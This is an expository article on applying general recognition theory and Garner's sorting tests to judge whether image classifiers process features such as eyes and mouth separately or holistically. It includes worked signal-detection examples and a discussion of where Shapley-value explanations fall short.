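# Separable and holistic feature processing in image classifiers: tests based on general recognition theory

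## What it means to process features separately or as a whole

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a network that has learned to report whether the mouth of a drawn face is straight or smiling could be tested on four faces, which combine each mouth with narrow or wide eyes. The network may well classify most of them correctly even if its evidence about the mouth depends on the eyes. Wide eyes might raise the "smiling" score whatever the mouth, or they might make the two mouths harder to tell apart. A single accuracy figure would not show either effect.

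Psychologists have studied whether people process features separately or as a whole for more than half a century, and they developed most of the tools for testing it. In *Identifying Sources of Configurality in Three Face Processing Tasks*, Mestry, Menneer and colleagues (2012) had people detect changes to the eyes and mouths of upright and inverted faces. They analysed the responses with general recognition theory (GRT), which represents the perceptual effects of each stimulus as a distribution over several dimensions. The kind of dependence they found changed with the task and the orientation of the face, so even for people and this one pair of features, no single answer holds across tasks.

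### Garner's sorting task

In *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, Algom and Fitousi trace the field's agreed definition of separable and integral dimensions to the psychologist Wendell Garner. Two dimensions are separable when observers can attend to one and ignore the other, as with colour and shape. They are integral when observers cannot easily do this, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour.

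Garner's test is a speeded sorting task. Fitousi (2021), in *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces*, applied it to faces: people sorted them as angry or happy, against the clock, and tried to ignore whether the face was a man's or a woman's. In the baseline block every face has the same gender. In the filtering block gender varies at random from trial to trial. In a correlated block it changes in step with the emotion, so that, say, all the men are angry and all the women happy. Mean response times (RT) then give two scores:

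$$\text{Garner interference} = RT_{\text{filtering}} - RT_{\text{baseline}}$$

$$\text{Redundancy gain} = RT_{\text{baseline}} - RT_{\text{correlated}}$$

Both scores are zero for separable dimensions and positive for integral ones, where irrelevant variation slows people down and correlated variation helps them. Experimenters mostly use response times because people make hardly any errors in this task (Soto, Zheng and colleagues, 2017, *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory*).

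Slower sorting in the filtering block can have more than one cause. The block contains four different stimuli where the baseline block has two, and Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, point out that sorting may slow down simply because there are more stimuli to confuse. Burns, in *Garner Interference Is Not Solely Driven By Stimulus Uncertainty*, argues that this uncertainty is not the only cause. Niv, Moran and Algom added a new kind of baseline condition and found no evidence that stimulus uncertainty contributes at all. They attributed the interference to the irrelevant variation itself. But variation can slow sorting without altering what anyone perceives, since, as Soto and colleagues describe, a changing irrelevant feature may briefly pull attention away from the relevant one.

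The opposite mistake is also possible, because dimensions can pass the test for separability even when particular combinations of their values affect responses. Fitousi recounts an experiment by Le Gal and Bruce in which people sorted faces by emotion or by gender with no Garner interference in either direction. But they responded faster to angry men and surprised women than to surprised men and angry women.

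Garner wanted several tests to agree before calling a pair of dimensions integral. Blunden and colleagues list the usual tests other than interference. When people judge how similar two stimuli are, differences on separable dimensions add up (city-block distance, $|\Delta x| + |\Delta y|$), whereas differences on integral dimensions combine as a straight-line distance ($\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2}$). People also group integral stimuli by overall resemblance, and they are slower to learn which dimension to attend to when the dimensions are integral. These tests do not always agree, and many supposedly integral pairs fall between the two distance rules.

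That suggests a continuum, and recent data fit one. In *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps*, Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2026) showed people maps of eleven western US states, each with a symbol, and asked them to click on the state with a high value of one property while another property varied. Colour and shape were the most separable pair, and size and orientation the least. Performance also depended on which property in the pair was relevant to the task. Separability can therefore be asymmetric. For example, a network's evidence about the mouth may be unaffected by the eyes even though its evidence about the eyes shifts with the mouth.

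Response times are of little use for studying an ordinary classifier, because it performs the same computation for every image. An experimenter can instead examine its errors and internal values.

### Layers, activations and logits

A classifier receives an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer combines numbers from the layer before, using weights set during training, and outputs a number called its activation. The activations of one layer can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so images of four kinds of face give four clouds of points. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network's response is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities.

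Converting logits to probabilities can change whether two features appear to interact. Suppose that a narrow-eyed face with a straight mouth has equal logits for "smiling" and "straight", and that a smiling mouth and wide eyes each shift the difference between the logits by 2 in favor of "smiling". On the logit scale, the two contributions add. On the probability scale, the smile raises the probability of "smiling" from 0.50 to 0.88 for a narrow-eyed face, but only from 0.88 to 0.98 for a wide-eyed face.

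The two dominant designs for image classifiers are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, using the same weights at every position. Each unit in an early layer therefore depends only on a small area of the image, and units in deeper layers depend on larger areas. In a large picture of a face, the network cannot combine information about the eyes and mouth until a fairly late layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers with a code for its position. Even its first layer can combine information from all the patches, including those showing the eyes and mouth. The design alone does not determine whether a network of either kind actually combines this information.

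The choice of layer and the way its activations are summarised therefore affect whether features appear to be processed separately or as a whole. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), for example, took activations from early, middle and late layers of the convolutional network VGG-16 and averaged each feature map over all image positions. This averaging is common and convenient, but it discards information about where in the image a feature occurred.

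### Signal detection in one dimension

An observer's errors are more informative than the percentage of correct answers alone, and signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse them. Engineers developed the theory for radar, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s. It models a yes-or-no judgement as a comparison between noisy evidence and a criterion. For example, an observer might judge whether a mouth is smiling. Each presentation yields some amount of evidence $x$. The values of $x$ form a bell-shaped distribution for straight mouths and another for smiling mouths, which has a higher mean but overlaps the first. The observer answers "smiling" whenever $x$ exceeds the criterion. That answer is a hit if the mouth is smiling and a false alarm if it is straight.

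The distance between the two distributions, in units of their common standard deviation, is d′ (d-prime):

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{smiling}} - \mu_{\text{straight}}}{\sigma} = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ and $F$ are the hit and false-alarm rates, and $z$ converts a proportion into the matching position on the normal curve. If the means are 0 and 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the criterion is 1, the observer scores 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Lowering the criterion to 0.5 raises these rates to 93% and 31%. With equal numbers of each mouth, accuracy falls from 84% to 81%, but d′ stays at 2. The observer answers "smiling" more readily but can tell the mouths apart as well as before.

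Suppose a network gives 84% and 16% for narrow-eyed faces, and 93% and 31% for wide-eyed ones. Wide eyes may have lowered the criterion by half a unit, or they may have raised both distributions of evidence by half a unit and left the criterion unchanged. Both changes produce the same four numbers, so the one-dimensional theory cannot separate a change in the evidence from a change in the decision. In GRT, the first possibility is called a failure of decisional separability and the second a failure of perceptual separability.

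Bias can also look like an effect of the whole face. In *The perceptual saliency of fearful eyes and smiles*, people were more inclined to report eyes when the face had its normal layout and a mouth when the layout was scrambled. In both cases that part was at the top of the picture, so a general tendency to report things in the upper half may explain the pattern.

### Three properties under two words

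"Separable" has another meaning in machine learning, and "holistic" has several in psychology. Three properties in particular get confused.

Perceptual separability means that the evidence about one feature, such as the mouth, has the same distribution whatever the eyes look like. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary (a line, in two dimensions) separates all members of one from all members of the other. Sensitivity to arrangement, or configural information, means that the response changes when the same parts are in different positions.

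A network can have linear separability without perceptual separability. For example, its evidence for a smile might be 0 for a straight mouth with narrow eyes, 1 for a straight mouth with wide eyes, 3 for a smile with narrow eyes and 5 for a smile with wide eyes, with very little noise. A cut-off at 2 sorts the mouths perfectly, but wide eyes raise the evidence for both mouths. High accuracy from a linear readout (a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off) therefore doesn't prove that a network registers its features independently.

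Conversely, even when perceptual separability is perfect, there may be no straight line that separates the classes. Suppose a network represents eyes and mouth on two axes, each with a value of 0 or 1 and neither affected by the other, and has to sort faces into "matched" (0,0 and 1,1) and "mismatched" (0,1 and 1,0). Each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. No line can separate them because both pairs of corners have the same midpoint, which would have to lie on both sides of the line.

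A network's sensitivity to the arrangement of features does not determine whether it processes them separably. A network might represent eye shape, mouth shape and the distance between them on three unrelated axes, which would make it both sensitive to arrangement and fully separable. Another might discard position but still respond differently to the mouth depending on the shape of the eyes. Experiments that scramble the parts of an image therefore provide evidence about whether a network uses arrangement, but they do not by themselves test perceptual separability.

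Research on "holistic" face perception has had this sort of confusion for decades. Richler, Palmeri and Gauthier (2012), in *Meanings, Mechanisms, and Measures of Holistic Processing*, counted at least a dozen tasks that supposedly measure it. In the composite task, people judge one half of a face while trying to ignore the other, and "holistic" means a failure of selective attention. In the part-whole task, people recognise a feature better inside a face than alone, and they don't have to ignore anything. A person could show either effect without the other. More recently, Leong, Hussain Ismail and Estudillo, in *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, concluded that the composite task, the part-whole task and the effect of turning faces upside down measure different mechanisms.

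The same stimuli can show some signs of holistic processing but not others. In *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (Cheng and Little, 2025), schematic faces varied in the distance between the eyes and the height of the lips. People showed the composite effect, and there were signs that the dimensions were integral. But response times gave no strong evidence that people pooled the two features into a single channel, which is the strongest sense of "holistic". In the best model, people processed the features in parallel on some trials and one after the other on others. In work with GRT, the word has a weaker sense. Soto and colleagues call properties holistic if observers cannot process them independently.

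### Why explanations depend on the answer

Engineers often explain a classifier's output with feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to that output. According to *H-Sets* (2026), most such methods measure each feature's effect separately and miss interactions between features, which are especially common in image classification.

The Shapley value, which the widely used SHAP method computes, shows where this goes wrong. It averages the change in output from adding a feature over all the combinations of other features that might already be present. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, work with an equivalent form that is easier to grasp. Split the output into a constant, a term for each feature alone and a term for each combination, then divide every joint term equally among its members. With two features, the mouth's share is

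$$\phi_{\text{mouth}} = f_{\text{mouth}} + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{eyes, mouth}}$$

This number is the mouth's own contribution if the joint term is zero; otherwise it mixes that contribution with part of the joint effect. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where the features are independent, average zero, and all equal 1 for the input being explained. Each feature gets the same share, although changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ would move the output twice as much as the same change in $X_1$. For a plain product of such features, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that every feature gets an equal part of the output regardless of its own value.

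Enouen and Liu prove the general version: SHAP values are enough to settle every hypothesis about a family of models if and only if no model in the family contains an interaction. "Interaction" in this theorem is narrower than a failure of perceptual separability. If wide eyes add half a unit to the "smiling" logit whichever mouth is shown, perceptual separability fails at that logit, but the score is still a sum and the attribution is sound. In the earlier example with values 0, 1, 3 and 5, the smile adds 3 under narrow eyes and 4 under wide ones, so no single number for the mouth is right. Separability inside the network doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either, since the "matched" class depends only on the combination of features.

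Enouen and Liu also suggest training a model that can only add up separate contributions and comparing its accuracy with that of the full network. On tabular data, such additive models often do as well as the full network. On a bird-classification task with images, they were much less accurate. Either additive models are harder to train on images, or the networks rely on interactions that SHAP values obscure.

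## How general recognition theory defines independence

One-dimensional signal detection theory describes a face by a single quantity, such as the evidence for a smile. To show how the eyes affect judgements of the mouth, a model needs a second quantity for the eyes and an account of how the two can interact. Tanner published the first such model in 1956. According to Ashby and Wenger's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2023), his model allowed only one simple kind of interaction and assumed that observers always make the best possible decision.

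Over the next thirty years psychologists coined many more terms for interactions between dimensions, including separability, integrality and performance parity. They tied most of them to the results of particular tasks, as Garner did with his sorting times, and had no common theory to relate them. In *Varieties of perceptual independence*, Ashby and Townsend (1986) modelled what happens between seeing a stimulus and responding to it, and defined each kind of independence as a property of that model. They called the model general recognition theory, after Tanner's paper "Theory of recognition".

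### Four faces, four distributions

The most common design crosses two levels of a component A with two levels of a component B. In the face example, A can be the mouth ($A_1$ straight, $A_2$ smiling) and B the eyes ($B_1$ narrow, $B_2$ wide). The four stimuli in this 2×2 factorial design are $A_1B_1$, $A_1B_2$, $A_2B_1$ and $A_2B_2$. On each trial of the identification task, the observer sees one face and picks one of four responses, $a_1b_1$, $a_1b_2$, $a_2b_1$ or $a_2b_2$. The observer therefore reports both features, whereas in Garner's task observers report one and ignore the other. The experimenter makes the faces similar, or shows them briefly, so that observers make mistakes. The answers go into a confusion matrix, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each response.

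In the model, each presentation of a face produces a percept, which is a point $(x_1, x_2)$. The first coordinate is the perceived value of the mouth and the second is the perceived value of the eyes. Perception is noisy, so the same face produces a slightly different point each time. Each face therefore has its own probability distribution over the plane, with density $f_{ij}(x_1, x_2)$ for stimulus $A_iB_j$. Most applications assume that this is a bivariate Gaussian, which has a mean on each dimension, a variance on each dimension and a correlation $\rho$:

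$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} \mu_1 \\ \mu_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_1^2 & \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 \\ \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 & \sigma_2^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we plotted the percepts from many presentations of one face, they would form a round or oval cloud. The means determine its centre, and the variances determine its spread along each axis. If the correlation isn't zero, the cloud is a tilted oval.

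Ignoring the eyes and looking only at the mouth coordinate gives the marginal distribution,

$$g_{ij}(x_1) = \int f_{ij}(x_1, x_2)\, dx_2$$

which is the familiar bell curve from one-dimensional signal detection theory. There is a corresponding marginal $g_{ij}(x_2)$ for the eyes.

The observer then has to turn the point into a response. In one dimension, a single criterion cuts the line in two. In two dimensions, the observer needs decision bounds, which are lines or curves that divide the plane into regions. Two bounds that cross are enough for four regions, one for each response. If $R_{kl}$ is the region for response $a_kb_l$, then

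$$P(a_kb_l \mid A_iB_j) = \iint_{R_{kl}} f_{ij}(x_1, x_2)\, dx_1\, dx_2$$

The probability of a response to a face is the share of that face's distribution that falls in the response's region. The four shares for one face add up to 1 and predict one row of the confusion matrix. The regions are the same for all four faces, because the observer can use only the percept to decide which face is on the screen.

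For example, suppose each component has a mean of 0 at level 1 and 2 at level 2, all standard deviations are 1, all correlations are 0, and the bounds are the straight lines $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$. For the smiling, wide-eyed face $A_2B_2$, the mouth and eye coordinates each exceed 1 on 84.1% of trials. The integral is then the product $0.841 \times 0.841$, so the observer gets both features right on 70.8% of trials. The observer gets one feature wrong on 26.7% of trials and both wrong on 2.5%.

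This example has every kind of independence the theory defines, and changing one part of it at a time shows what each kind means.

### Perceptual independence

Components A and B are perceptually independent in stimulus $A_iB_j$ if and only if

$$f_{ij}(x_1, x_2) = g_{ij}(x_1)\, g_{ij}(x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2$$

Perceptual independence means that, over repeated presentations of one face, knowing how smiling the mouth looked on a trial doesn't help us predict how wide the eyes looked. If it fails with a positive correlation, the eyes tend to look wider than usual on trials when the mouth looks more smiling than usual. The image is the same on every trial, so the correlation comes from noise in perception.

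Suppose the correlation for $A_2B_2$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and nothing else changes. The observer still gets the mouth right on 84.1% of trials, and the eyes right equally often. But both answers are now right on 74.5% of trials rather than 70.8%, and both are wrong on 6.3% rather than 2.5%. An experimenter who recorded only the answers about the mouth would not detect the change.

The definition applies to one stimulus at a time, so independence may hold for three of the faces and fail for the fourth. The experimenter also shouldn't pool the stimuli when testing for independence. If wide eyes make every mouth look more smiling, $x_1$ and $x_2$ will be correlated across the whole set of faces because both are higher for wide-eyed faces, even though they could be independent within each face.

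For Gaussian distributions, zero correlation implies independence, but this isn't true in general. The coordinates of points spread evenly around a ring have zero correlation, yet knowing one coordinate limits the possible values of the other. The definition therefore uses the whole distribution and doesn't require it to be Gaussian.

### Perceptual separability

Perceptual separability compares stimuli that share a level of one component. The mouth is perceptually separable from the eyes if and only if

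$$g_{11}(x_1) = g_{12}(x_1) \quad \text{and} \quad g_{21}(x_1) = g_{22}(x_1) \quad \text{for all } x_1$$

The left-hand equation means that a straight mouth produces the same distribution of mouth percepts with narrow eyes as with wide ones. The right-hand equation means the same for a smiling mouth. If either equation fails, the mouth is defined as perceptually integral with the eyes.

Separability of the eyes from the mouth is a different condition:

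$$g_{11}(x_2) = g_{21}(x_2) \quad \text{and} \quad g_{12}(x_2) = g_{22}(x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_2$$

A can be perceptually separable from B even when B is not separable from A. In *Multidimensional Signal Detection Theory*, Ashby and Soto give an example in which changing B does not affect the perception of A, but raising A from level 1 to level 2 increases the mean perceived value of B. General recognition theory represents the asymmetry found in the map-symbol experiments the same way.

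Separability can fail even when the means stay the same. Suppose a smiling mouth has a mean of 2 whatever the eyes look like, but wide eyes double its standard deviation from 1 to 2. With the criterion at 1, the observer's recognition of the smile drops from 84.1% of trials to 69.1%. The mouth looks just as smiling on average, but separability fails because the distribution has changed.

The definition doesn't specify a mechanism for separability. Ashby and Soto describe one possible mechanism, from a model Ashby published in 1989, in which each component feeds into its own channel and the channels can influence each other. Perceptual separability holds if neither component feeds into the other's channel and the channels don't influence each other. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so finding separability doesn't prove that the system has two isolated channels.

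### Decisional separability

The two perceptual properties say nothing about how the observer decides. Decisional separability holds for the mouth if the observer uses the rule

$$\text{respond } a_2 \text{ if } x_1 > c, \text{ otherwise } a_1$$

with the same constant $c$ whatever the value of $x_2$. With the mouth on the horizontal axis, this bound is a vertical line. Decisional separability for the eyes requires a horizontal one.

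Suppose instead that the bound is the tilted line $x_1 = 1 + 0.4x_2$. When the eyes look narrow ($x_2 = 0$), the observer needs mouth evidence above 1 to call it a smile. When they look wide ($x_2 = 2$), the observer needs more than 1.8. The observer is therefore more reluctant to report a smile when the eyes look wide, even if the mouth looks the same. The criterion depends on how the eyes look on that trial, so the observer also applies the stricter criterion to a narrow-eyed face that happens to look wide-eyed.

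A tilted decision bound can be more accurate than one that satisfies decisional separability. For two equally frequent Gaussian categories, the most accurate bound is a straight line if their covariance matrices are equal, and generally a curve if they aren't. Even the straight line need not be parallel to an axis. Ashby and Soto note that decisional separability is optimal only under special conditions.

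### Equal hit rates from different failures

A drop in performance can come from perception or from the decision. In the mouth example, we assume that all variances are 1 and that the eyes are so easy to tell apart that the observer never confuses them. With narrow eyes, the means are 0 for a straight mouth and 2 for a smiling one, and the criterion is 1. The last two rows of the table show two possible effects of wide eyes.

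| Eyes | Mean, straight | Mean, smiling | Criterion | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow ($B_1$) | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 2.0 |
| Wide ($B_2$), smile looks weaker | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.579 | 0.159 | 1.2 |
| Wide ($B_2$), criterion is stricter | 0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.579 | 0.036 | 2.0 |

When the smile looks weaker, its mean is only 0.2 standard deviations above the criterion, so 57.9% of its Gaussian distribution lies above the criterion and the hit rate is 57.9%. The distribution for the straight mouth hasn't moved, so the false alarm rate stays at 15.9%. The two distributions are now closer together, so d′ falls to 1.2 and perceptual separability fails.

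If decisional separability fails because the criterion becomes stricter, the mean of the smile is again only 0.2 above the criterion and the hit rate is again 57.9%. But the criterion is also farther from the mean of the straight mouth, so the false-alarm rate falls to 3.6%, and d′ stays at 2.

We couldn't tell from hits alone whether the smile looks weaker or the criterion is stricter. The false alarms distinguish the two here, although lowering both means by 0.8 and leaving the criterion at 1 would also reproduce the last row, as in the one-dimensional example above. A drop in overall accuracy isn't enough to distinguish them either, because with equal numbers of each mouth, accuracy falls from 84% to 71% if the smile looks weaker and to 77% if the criterion is stricter.

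The example also shows why perceptual and decisional failures often occur together, although they are distinct. If wide eyes make the smile look weaker, the best criterion for wide-eyed faces drops from 1 to 0.6, halfway between the new means. Using the new criterion raises accuracy on these faces from 71.0% to 72.6%, but an observer who learns to make this adjustment no longer has decisional separability.

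None of the three properties implies another. If we start with four uncorrelated distributions and move the centre of one, perceptual independence still holds for every face, but perceptual separability fails. If we instead introduce a correlation in one face and leave all the marginal distributions unchanged, perceptual separability holds and perceptual independence fails. We can also tilt a decision bound, so that decisional separability fails, without changing any distribution, or change the distributions without moving the bounds. A finding about one property therefore isn't evidence about the others without further assumptions.

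### Several kinds of holism

GRT gives the word "holistic" several precise meanings. Ashby and Wenger work through a version of the composite task in which people judge the top half of a face and do worse when the two halves come from different people. In the model, component A is the identity of the top half and component B is the identity of the bottom half. The halves match in $A_1B_1$ and $A_2B_2$ and mismatch in $A_1B_2$ and $A_2B_1$.

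Ashby and Wenger start with a model that has no holism. Every stimulus has perceptual independence, both dimensions have perceptual and decisional separability, and all the variances are equal. With the numbers used so far, people would identify the top half correctly on 84.1% of trials whether or not the bottom half matched. They then add holism in different ways.

The bottom half can shift the means of the evidence about the top half, making top halves easier to tell apart in matching faces and harder in mismatching ones. For instance, a bottom half from person 2 might add 0.4 to the evidence that the top half is person 2, while a bottom half from person 1 subtracts 0.4. With the criterion still at 1, accuracy on the top half becomes 91.9% for matching faces and 72.6% for mismatching ones. This is a failure of perceptual separability, because the bottom half changes how the top half looks.

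A composite effect can also come from a shift in the decision bounds. Suppose people perceive the top half the same way whatever is below it, but set the criterion at 0.6 when the bottom half is person 2 and at 1.4 when it is person 1. If they always identify the bottom half correctly, accuracy is again 91.9% and 72.6%. The composite effect is the same size, but only decisional separability has failed.

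The remaining possibility is a correlation within each stimulus, positive when the halves match and negative when they don't. According to Ashby and Wenger, this is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "holistic" or "configural", because the parts of a single face are perceived dependently. But if the bounds are straight lines parallel to the axes, the correlation doesn't affect accuracy on one half alone, and people would still get the top half right on 84.1% of trials whether the halves matched or not. Detecting the correlation requires knowing how often people get both halves right or both wrong, and in the composite task they judge only one half. Ashby and Wenger cite 2008 simulations by Richler, Gauthier and others, who similarly concluded that the standard composite task can't test whether holism is an effect within a single stimulus.

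Mestry and colleagues made the same translation for faces with upright or inverted eyes and mouths. Perceptual independence fails if the perceived orientation of the eyes varies with that of the mouth over presentations of one face. Perceptual separability fails if, for example, people are better at judging the eyes when the mouth is upright. Decisional separability fails if, for example, people are more willing to call the mouth upright when the eyes are upright. Any of these failures, alone or combined, could produce the differences in accuracy and response time that researchers have taken as signs of configural processing. Mestry and colleagues therefore object to treating such a difference as proof of holistic perception, which may predict the difference but isn't necessarily its only possible cause.

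One researcher could therefore call faces holistic because the eyes change how the mouth looks, while another denies it because the noise in the two features is uncorrelated, and both could be right. Anyone who claims that an image classifier's processing is "holistic" likewise needs to say which property fails, and for which feature.

*An observer model version of general recognition theory* points out that the theory's dimensional space is arbitrary and that the theory can show whether dimensions interact but not how. For example, a smile might look weaker next to wide eyes because the observer takes in less of the mouth, or because one channel suppresses another. Either effect would appear in the model as a shifted mean. The paper links the theory to a model defined on the stimulus itself, which makes it easier to study which information an observer uses.

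### Evidence for the assumptions

The definitions are only useful if the model describes real observers reasonably well, and its success in fitting confusion matrices is one reason to think it does. For decades, the best model of identification errors was the Luce-Shepard choice model, in which the chance of mistaking one stimulus for another depends on how similar they are and how biased the observer is towards each response. Ashby and Wenger report that GRT fitted better, often with fewer free parameters, in virtually every comparison where the stimuli differed on only a couple of dimensions. They still consider the older model useful when stimuli differ on many unknown dimensions.

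Ashby and Soto (2016), in *The Neural Basis of General Recognition Theory*, reviewed what neuroscience implies about the theory's validity. They examined the assumptions that perception comes before a separate decision stage, that perception is always noisy, that every task requires a decision, and that decision bounds can describe how people decide. When Ashby and Townsend proposed the theory, only the assumption about noise had independent support.

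That support is now overwhelming. Even a constant light emits a varying number of photons, and Ashby and Soto cite an estimate that between 67% and 89% of the photons that reach the eye are never absorbed by a light-sensitive cell. Neurons also fire spontaneously and respond differently to identical inputs. Several studies have found that fluctuations in sensory neurons are correlated with fluctuations in the observer's responses, so this variability doesn't simply average out.

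Some of the best evidence for separate perceptual and decision stages comes from monkeys. In a 1977 experiment by Rolls, Judge and Sanghera, monkeys learned that one image came with a reward and another with an unpleasant taste, and then the experimenters swapped the outcomes. Neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, responded to the images as before. If these neurons carried out the decision about which image was "good", their responses should have changed. In similar experiments, the responses of neurons at later stages, outside visual cortex, did change.

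Simple judgements also seem to involve a decision stage. When monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, neurons in a visual area called MT fire at a steady rate that depends on the motion's strength. In a parietal area called LIP, firing builds up over time and reaches the same level just before the monkey responds, however strong the motion was. We would expect this if LIP accumulates the evidence from MT until there is enough for a decision.

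However, the two stages can interact. After monkeys learned to categorise faces or fish, many neurons in inferotemporal cortex became more sensitive to the features that mattered for the task. Ashby and Soto attribute this to attention, which GRT can represent as a smaller perceptual variance on the relevant dimension. In their own work with people, training on categories with a decisionally separable bound made new dimensions more perceptually separable, but only after fairly extensive training. The distinction between perception and decision may still be sound, but whether two features are perceptually separable can depend on what the observer has learned to do with them.

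The assumption about decision bounds has the weakest support. Ashby and Soto distinguish two ways people learn categories. One uses explicit rules, such as "call it a smile if the corners of the mouth are high enough", which bounds describe well. The other is gradual, procedural learning from feedback. In experiments by Casale, Roeder and Ashby, people learned to sort stimuli into categories and then had to sort new stimuli to which the same bound applied. They transferred their learning almost perfectly when the bound was parallel to an axis, but showed no transfer when it was diagonal. In the diagonal case, they had apparently learned which response went with each region they had seen, rather than a line they could extend to new regions. A diagonal bound fitted to such a person's responses may summarise them well without corresponding to anything the person used.

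The kind of learning people rely on depends partly on how the experimenter sets up the task. Ashby and Soto describe two experiments with nine stimuli, made from three levels of each of two components. In one, people saw beforehand that the stimuli formed a 3×3 grid, and their response keys had the same layout. The best-fitting model had decisional separability on both dimensions. In the other, nobody told them about the grid, and the responses were randomly assigned letters of the alphabet. The best-fitting model violated decisional separability, although the stimuli formed the same grid.

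## How the properties are inferred from errors, and where the inference fails

An experimenter can count an observer's errors but cannot see the percepts and decision bounds behind them. To infer these from the counts, researchers either compare a few summary statistics or fit a complete model. Soto and colleagues wrote grtools, a package for the statistical language R, which does both. They illustrate it with simulated data from an observer who identifies faces by emotion (component A) and gender (component B), with 250 trials for each kind of face:

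| Stimulus | "Happy, male" | "Sad, male" | "Happy, female" | "Sad, female" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Happy male ($A_1B_1$) | 140 | 36 | 34 | 40 |
| Sad male ($A_2B_1$) | 89 | 91 | 4 | 66 |
| Happy female ($A_1B_2$) | 85 | 5 | 90 | 70 |
| Sad female ($A_2B_2$) | 20 | 59 | 8 | 163 |

### Comparing faces that share a feature

To see whether gender affects reports of emotion, we can ignore the gender half of each response. The observer called the happy male happy on 140 + 34 = 174 trials (69.6%) and the happy female happy on 175 (70.0%). The observer called the sad male sad on 157 trials (62.8%) but the sad female sad on 222 (88.8%). Marginal response invariance holds for emotion if

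$$P(a_i \mid A_iB_1) = P(a_i \mid A_iB_2) \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2$$

Here it holds for happy faces but not for sad ones. The same sums for gender differ only slightly. The observer correctly identified the gender of male faces on 70.4% of trials when they were happy and 72.0% when they were sad. For female faces, the figures were 64.0% and 68.4%.

If emotion has both perceptual and decisional separability, marginal response invariance must hold, because neither the distribution of evidence for an emotion nor the criterion changes with the other feature. If invariance fails, at least one of the two properties fails. If it holds, that is weaker evidence for the properties, because two failures can cancel. In the mouth example, wide eyes might lower the evidence for a smile by 0.8 for both mouths while the observer also lowers the criterion by 0.8. Both properties would fail, but the response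 rates wouldn't change.

We next calculate d′ for emotion separately for male and female faces. If we treat "sad" as the signal, the hit rate for male faces is 0.628 and the false-alarm rate is 0.304, so d′ is 0.84. For female faces the rates are 0.888 and 0.300, and d′ is 1.74. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance ($z = -5.09$). For gender, d′ is 0.89 when the faces are happy and 1.06 when they are sad, a difference that could easily arise by chance ($z = -1.01$).

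The criterion is harder to interpret because its value depends on where we measure it from. For emotion, Soto and colleagues give −0.33 for male faces and −1.22 for female faces, a highly significant difference. These values are $-z(H)$, the criterion's position relative to the mean for sad faces. Relative to the mean for happy faces, the criterion is at 0.51 for male faces and 0.52 for female faces, nearly the same. The simplest interpretation is that sad women look sadder than sad men to this observer, while happy faces and the criterion have the same positions for both genders. So a change in the reported criterion doesn't by itself show that the observer decided differently.

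If decisional separability holds, unequal values of d′ mean that perceptual separability fails. But suppose that the mouth has perceptual separability and the observer uses the tilted bound $x_1 = 1 + 0.4x_2$. If the percepts are uncorrelated for narrow-eyed faces but have a correlation of 0.5 for wide-eyed ones, the hit and false-alarm rates give d′ values of 1.86 and 2.29, respectively. An experimenter who assumed decisional separability would wrongly conclude that the eyes change how the mouth looks.

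### Comparing the two answers about one face

The analyses so far compare different faces. To test perceptual independence, we need to look at the two answers about the same face. Report independence, which grtools calls sampling independence, means that

$$P(a_kb_l \mid A_iB_j) = P(a_k \mid A_iB_j)\,P(b_l \mid A_iB_j)$$

The observer called the happy male happy on 69.6% of trials and male on 70.4%. If the answers were independent, both would be right on 49.0% of trials and both wrong on 9.0%. The actual figures are 56.0% and 16.0%, so the observer got both right or both wrong more often than independence predicts.

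The package tests each of the four cells separately. For this face the p-values are 0.116, 0.040, 0.025 and 0.022, so one cell passes and three fail. But all four tests are of the same departure from independence, since every cell in the row differs from its expected value by the same 7 percentage points. An ordinary chi-squared test of association on the four counts gives 27.8 with one degree of freedom, which is very strong evidence against report independence.

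Splitting the trials by the answer about gender also shows the association. The observer called the sad male sad on 91 of 180 trials (51%) when they correctly called him a man, and on 66 of 70 (94%) when they mistook him for a woman. The package compares d′ and the criterion between such subsets. If perceptual independence holds, and decisional separability holds on both dimensions, the two answers are independent and each statistic must be the same in both subsets.

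The table sets out what each result allows an experimenter to conclude.

| Test | Guaranteed to pass if | A failure means | A pass could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal response invariance | The dimension has perceptual and decisional separability | At least one of them fails | Failures that cancel out |
| Equal marginal d′ | The same | At least one of them fails | An equal shift of both means |
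| Equal marginal criterion | The same | At least one of them fails | A criterion that moves along with the mean used as its reference |
| Report independence | The stimulus has perceptual independence and both dimensions have decisional separability | At least one of these fails | Failures that cancel out, or dependence that doesn't affect the response rates |

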